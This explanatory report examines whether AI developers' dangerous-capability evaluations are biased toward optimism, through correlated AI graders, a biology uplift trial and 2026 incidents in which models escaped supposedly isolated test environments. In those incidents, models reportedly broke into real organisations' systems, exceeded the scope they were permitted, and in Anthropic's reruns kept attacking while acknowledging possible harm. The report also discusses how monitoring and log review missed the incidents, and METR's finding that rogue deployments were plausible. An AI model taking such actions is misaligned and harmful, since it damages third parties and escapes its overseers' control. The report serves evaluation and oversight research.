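Such vagueness would help a company that wanted a mild verdict, but hurried or careless reporting could also produce it. The study of German loans could separate these explanations because lenders benefited from a low risk estimate on only some of the loans. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer would be to compare its effort on tests it wants its model to pass with its effort on tests it would rather the model fail.

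According to Google's model card, its set-up for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that developers use to advertise their models, generated several attempts and chose among them. On the AI research test, Google at first counted only one attempt, according to Stein-Perlman. An incentive to score high on advertised benchmarks and low on danger tests would produce this pattern. But Google ran 50 trials of its situational awareness challenges, so it did not keep attempts low across all its danger tests, and different teams may have made different choices.

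### AI graders that make the same mistakes

Developers use AI models to help check test results. Google, for example, combined AI and human review to look for faulty test runs and cheating. If different developers' models make the same mistakes in checking, the developers can reach the same wrong result without sharing a test.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They compared each pair of models within two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions.

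In the smaller collection of models, pairs gave the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions that both got wrong. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would have produced 33% agreement. In the larger collection, pairs agreed on 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

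Kim and colleagues also found that when they used one model's answers to mark the others, this overrated models less accurate than the grading model and underrated models more accurate than it. Correct answers were marked wrong whenever the grading model's own answer was wrong.

Suppose an older model uses its own answers to grade a newer model on 100 questions. The older model gets 80 right and the newer one gets 90 right. The newer model is right on 78 of the questions the older model gets right and on 12 of the 20 it gets wrong. Both models are wrong on the remaining eight of those 20, and they give the same answer on about five. The newer model therefore receives a score of about 83 (78 plus 5) instead of 90. A developer that used an older model to judge a more capable successor could underestimate the successor in this way, though a reliable answer key would prevent the error.

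Errors are still correlated in the newest models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, on 400 pairs of answers for which the better one was known. Each model picked the better answer 91–93% of the time. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. By the formula for correlated opinions, the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent graders.

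On 300 pairs from a dataset about safety, the correlation was 0.60, and the three models' majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly less than their average of 71%. Adding weaker models with different errors can make a panel more independent. On the first dataset, six leading models counted as only 1.9 independent graders, but adding five weaker open models raised this to 3.8. However, the mixed panel's majority vote was still less accurate than that of the three leading models.

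Changing the type of grader may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI system that scores work against written criteria, and found that the two made correlated errors. The language models also tended to give lower marks than human raters did, which in a capability test would make a model look weaker and therefore safer.

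None of these studies used dangerous-capability tests. Many cyber tests do not need an AI grader, because software can check whether a program crashed. Researchers have measured the correlation between graders well, but not its effect on developers' safety verdicts.

### Experts who underestimate AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects forecasts from AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates AI progress. If developers also underestimate progress, they may test too rarely or set safety margins that are too small for the actual pace.

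Developers' forecasts could be better than the expert panel's because developers see results from their own unreleased models, or worse because they have a commercial stake in what they conclude. The finding shows that informed people can err together in one direction, but it does not measure the developers' error.

Experts have also overestimated what AI can do. Subject experts and skilled forecasters surveyed before a laboratory trial in 2025 predicted that 27% of novices with AI help would complete a set of virus-production tasks, compared with 12% of those without it. In the trial, about 6% of each group did. Forecasters can overestimate AI's practical effects even while underestimating its benchmark scores.

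### The biology trial and precautionary thresholds

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the results of that trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of the time. Over eight weeks and up to 39 four-hour sessions, participants attempted tasks that model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the laboratory work, and the AI models had no safety classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests.

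The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was well within what chance could produce.

Other results were more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 procedural steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

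In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it thought the model might have dangerous biological capabilities. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July. Opus 4 was among the models available to the trial's participants from the start, so the results bear directly on Anthropic's judgment.

It gave no sign that AI at that level would turn many novices into capable virologists. That is evidence against the view that developers always understate risk. The same generation of models outperformed experts on several biology benchmarks, so the result also fits the suspicion that knowledge tests exaggerate practical danger.

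The trial does not show that the declarations were mistaken, for three reasons. First, too few participants succeeded for a trial of its size to detect an effect reliably. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the lower rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Second, the trial had its own elicitation problem. Participants received four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with AI access never uploaded an image to the models. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and a novice could not easily tell they were wrong. Someone more skilled or better equipped might have got more help from the models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

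Third, a developer can make a precautionary declaration without believing that the danger is probable. If it adds safeguards whenever it sees a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, about nine in ten of its declarations should turn out to be unnecessary. One apparent false alarm is therefore compatible with an accurate risk judgment. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so it cannot settle whether later declarations were justified.

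Caution may also have been relatively easy in these cases, because both companies could still release their products after adding safeguards. A verdict that forbade release would have hurt them far more. Developers could therefore be cautious about one risk and optimistic about another without any change in their honesty or skill.

As a precaution, Google sets its alert thresholds well below its danger thresholds. Whether this is enough depends on how much of a model's ability the tests miss, known as the elicitation gap. An alert set at half the dangerous level will catch a dangerous model if the test shows 60% of its ability, but not if it shows only 20%. Google's first RE-Bench score was roughly 20% of its corrected score.

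### How far shared optimism is established

Meta's, Google's and Anthropic's scores were all lower than those obtained with better elicitation, or at least with different methods. This fits a shared optimistic bias, but Stein-Perlman describes the cases as cherry-picked and says that public information does not allow a systematic analysis. The cases show that large underestimates happened at several companies, but not that such errors are typical.

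The evidence for correlation between AI graders is much firmer, but its connection to developers' verdicts is uncertain. Test recognition and commercial incentives could plausibly produce correlated optimism, but there is little direct measurement of either effect. In biology, the best experiment is some evidence against it. It is therefore reasonable to suspect correlated optimism in developers' cyber and AI research scores, but it is unproven for their verdicts as a whole. The failures of test isolation in 2026 are separate evidence because they concern what testers believed about their own set-ups.

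An outside tester could measure the bias by repeating a random sample of each developer's tests on the same models with the best available elicitation. If four developers' original scores were 40%, 45%, 50% and 55% of the tester's, the developers would share a large bias. If they were 40%, 90%, 100% and 130%, the bias would be mainly one company's. The tester would need access to versions of the models without safeguards, and some of the tests would have to involve people doing real tasks, because benchmark results can misrepresent real-world danger even with perfect elicitation.

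## Test environments wrongly believed to be isolated, 2026

Between January and July 2026, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. One contractor, Irregular, ran the tests for all four developers in an environment that was supposed to be disconnected from the internet but wasn't. As far as the companies' statements show, nobody noticed until late July, when a different failure at OpenAI led Anthropic to check its records.

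### One contractor and four developers

Irregular, a Tel Aviv company with about 35 employees, is one of the few specialists in advanced security tests for AI models, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*. In the tests at issue, a model had to break into a simulated company network and find a hidden piece of information. Developers switch off some of a model's safeguards for such tests, which is safe only if the model cannot reach real systems.

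Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that the company told its models they were in a simulation without internet access, and that neither it nor Irregular knew otherwise. OpenAI (2026) also says its tests were meant to be isolated. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that gave its model internet access (Pardesi and Dey, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*). Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had inadvertently broken into three companies' systems (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). Irregular then confirmed that all four developers' cases were part of the same issue.

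| Developer | When its models reached real systems | How it found out | When it went public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January, and from April onwards | Its own reviews, in July and August | 30 July and 9 September |
| OpenAI | Not stated | From Irregular, 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | Early July | From Irregular | 5 August |
| Google | May | From Irregular, late July | 18 September |

The tests had internet access because Irregular had not configured their isolation controls, its chief executive told Bloomberg in November, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). He also cited time pressure, and in Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the company says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to run a set of tests. Anthropic also mentions a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. In one exercise, the fictional target company's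 name matched a real website, and Irregular's usual check for such overlaps missed it.

The consequences were limited. One of Anthropic's models accessed a database containing several hundred rows of an organisation's data, and another published malicious software that ran on 15 systems. Meta's model changed a website's database. None of the companies has said when the error began. The earliest known incident dates from January, so the environment had been open at least some of the time for about six months before anyone noticed.

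### Why the developers' agreement was no evidence

If a regulator had asked the four developers in June how likely their outside security tests were to harm anyone else, all four would probably have answered "low", because they believed the tests were isolated. The regulator would have had no outlier to question, and the four answers would have counted as little more than one independent judgment, because they all depended on how Irregular had set up its environment. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on that configuration as its only layer of defence.

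Suppose also that the regulator had initially put a 5% chance on the environment being open. If every developer would have called it isolated even if it was open, four such answers would have left the chance at 5%. But if each developer had independently tested the environment with a method that misses an open connection 10% of the time, four tests that found no open connection would have cut the chance to about one in 190,000.

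If the regulator had asked which contractors the developers used, it would have learned that one contractor's mistake could affect all four developers, but not that Irregular had made one.

Reading the test records was an unreliable way to find the error. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Hacking exercises also produce so much suspicious-looking activity that ordinary monitoring tools raise too many false alarms. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of records afterwards. Its July search found incidents in six of 141,006 runs. A random sample of 1,000 of those runs would have had about a 4% chance of including at least one of the six. Testing the connection directly would have been far more reliable, because it was open whether or not a model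 used it to attack anyone.

### How a failure elsewhere exposed the error

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw and had then entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests and began searching its test records for signs that Claude had reached the internet. By 24 July, it had found three incidents, the earliest from April.

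Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. Waiting for complaints would not have worked, at least in Anthropic's cases, because the first two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

OpenAI's disclosure concerned a different environment and a different cause, but it gave Anthropic a reason to check its own tests by showing that a model could leave a test its developer thought secure and attack a real company. A reported failure like this is evidence about outcomes. If OpenAI had instead announced that its tests were secure, Anthropic would have had only another judgment that matched its own, and peers' judgments may all depend on the same source.

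A reported failure still helps only if other firms search well. Anthropic's first search missed a set of records from tests that also had internet access. The company found them in August while preparing material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which an AI model then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

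METR (2026) reported on 31 August that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of AI agents hacking third parties. The scan is better evidence than an unchecked assurance because it could have found such hacking, but Anthropic's missed incident shows that a first scan can overlook a case.

Comparing developers by the number of incidents they report would also be misleading. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in Irregular's tests and Meta one, but Meta reviewed a little over 10,000 records of its model's activity, according to EconoTimes, compared with Anthropic's 481 million. If regulators treated the firm with the most reported incidents as the worst, firms would have a reason to search less.

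### Failures with other causes

The shared contractor explains only some of the year's failures. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's models had to break through the isolation, while in Irregular's tests the connection was already open.

In a third case, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave models internet access to make test conditions closer to a real attacker's. It did not tell the models explicitly how they could use the connection. According to OpenAI, the institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the permitted scope. Two involved an OpenAI model and the rest involved another developer's models. The institute detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the test began, and contained the activity within about an hour.

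The phrase "same issue" needs some caution even for Irregular's cases, because it also makes the contractor's record look better. Computer scientist Alan Woodward accused the company of making several break-ins sound like one, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026). Anthropic's first three reported incidents each involved a different fictional scenario. But Anthropic and OpenAI also attribute their cases to unintended internet access in Irregular's environment, so Irregular's word is not the only evidence for a common source.

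### Was it optimism about risk?

This case is not evidence that AI developers tend to understate risks. The developers missed a configuration error, which is a mistake about a matter of fact rather than an optimistic estimate of an uncertain quantity such as a probability of default. They also had nothing obvious to gain from an open connection.

A false assumption can make every risk judgment that relies on it too low. Suppose a developer thinks that a model with internet access would attack an outside system in one of every 10,000 runs, and that there is a one in 1,000 chance that the test environment has internet access. It will put the risk at one in ten million per run. If the environment does have access, the risk is one in 10,000 per run, a thousand times higher. Every developer that made the same assumption would be wrong by the same factor, however carefully it had estimated the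 model's behaviour.

The companies' first explanations of the incidents are closer to ordinary risk judgments. In July, Anthropic described its cases as nearer to an operational failure than to misbehaviour by the models, whose outputs had expressed a belief that they were in a simulation. OpenAI wrote that its model had mistaken a real website for part of the exercise. Irregular said the incident it described revealed nothing particularly notable about any model's capabilities or behaviour.

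In September, Anthropic withdrew part of its explanation. It had rerun its Mythos 5 model from points in the original record, with clearer signs that the environment was real. The model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had acted recklessly and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. It also concluded that the company had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs.

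A later review of the AISI case found similar behaviour. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project and often acknowledged the possible harm but went ahead. These findings do not show that OpenAI misjudged its model, but all three companies had offered mild explanations, and Anthropic corrected its own after testing it experimentally.

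### Outside checks and later changes

Irregular cut off all internet access for the models it tests and did not plan to restore it until it had a new process for containing them, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). It also promised a paper on good practice but had not announced a publication date by early November.

Anthropic paused external cyber tests of unreleased models and resumed them under new conditions. Testers must now isolate their environments by default, verify the isolation before every evaluation, state in the instructions what the model may attack, and monitor it in real time. Verification matters most for the error described here, because testers no longer have to assume that an environment is isolated.

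Before the incidents came to light, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. It concluded that AI agents inside the four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not make them highly robust. METR asked the same absolute question of all four companies and tried not to invite comparisons between them, so it could find a problem they had in common.

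That assessment covered the developers' internal use of AI, so it does not show whether METR would have found the fault in Irregular's environment. The assessment also depended on the companies' cooperation. Any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing, and METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

In October, METR gained stronger access to one developer, Anthropic. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a METR team would have employee-like access and publish its own risk assessments. The team has six researchers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto publication, though it can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories. The company compares the arrangement to the way regulators place examiners inside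 the largest banks.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, shows what such access can add. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It reached that view by comparing evidence about the models with a stated criterion.

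*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which three US agencies (NIST, the NSA and CISA) issued on 16 October, lists ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and testing. The agencies ask developers to share information about incidents and near-misses with the government and, where appropriate, to tell the public as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

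Near-misses could expose a shared error before it causes harm. When Anthropic checked its test environments in August, it found several misconfigurations that models had used without compromising any outside system. Other developers could look for the same faults if they knew about them.

Voluntary disclosure can be slow. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, complains that Google took about four months to confirm its May incident. According to Irregular, Google heard about the incident only in late July, so about seven weeks of the delay came after that. If OpenAI had waited another seven weeks to disclose the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic might not have started its search until September.
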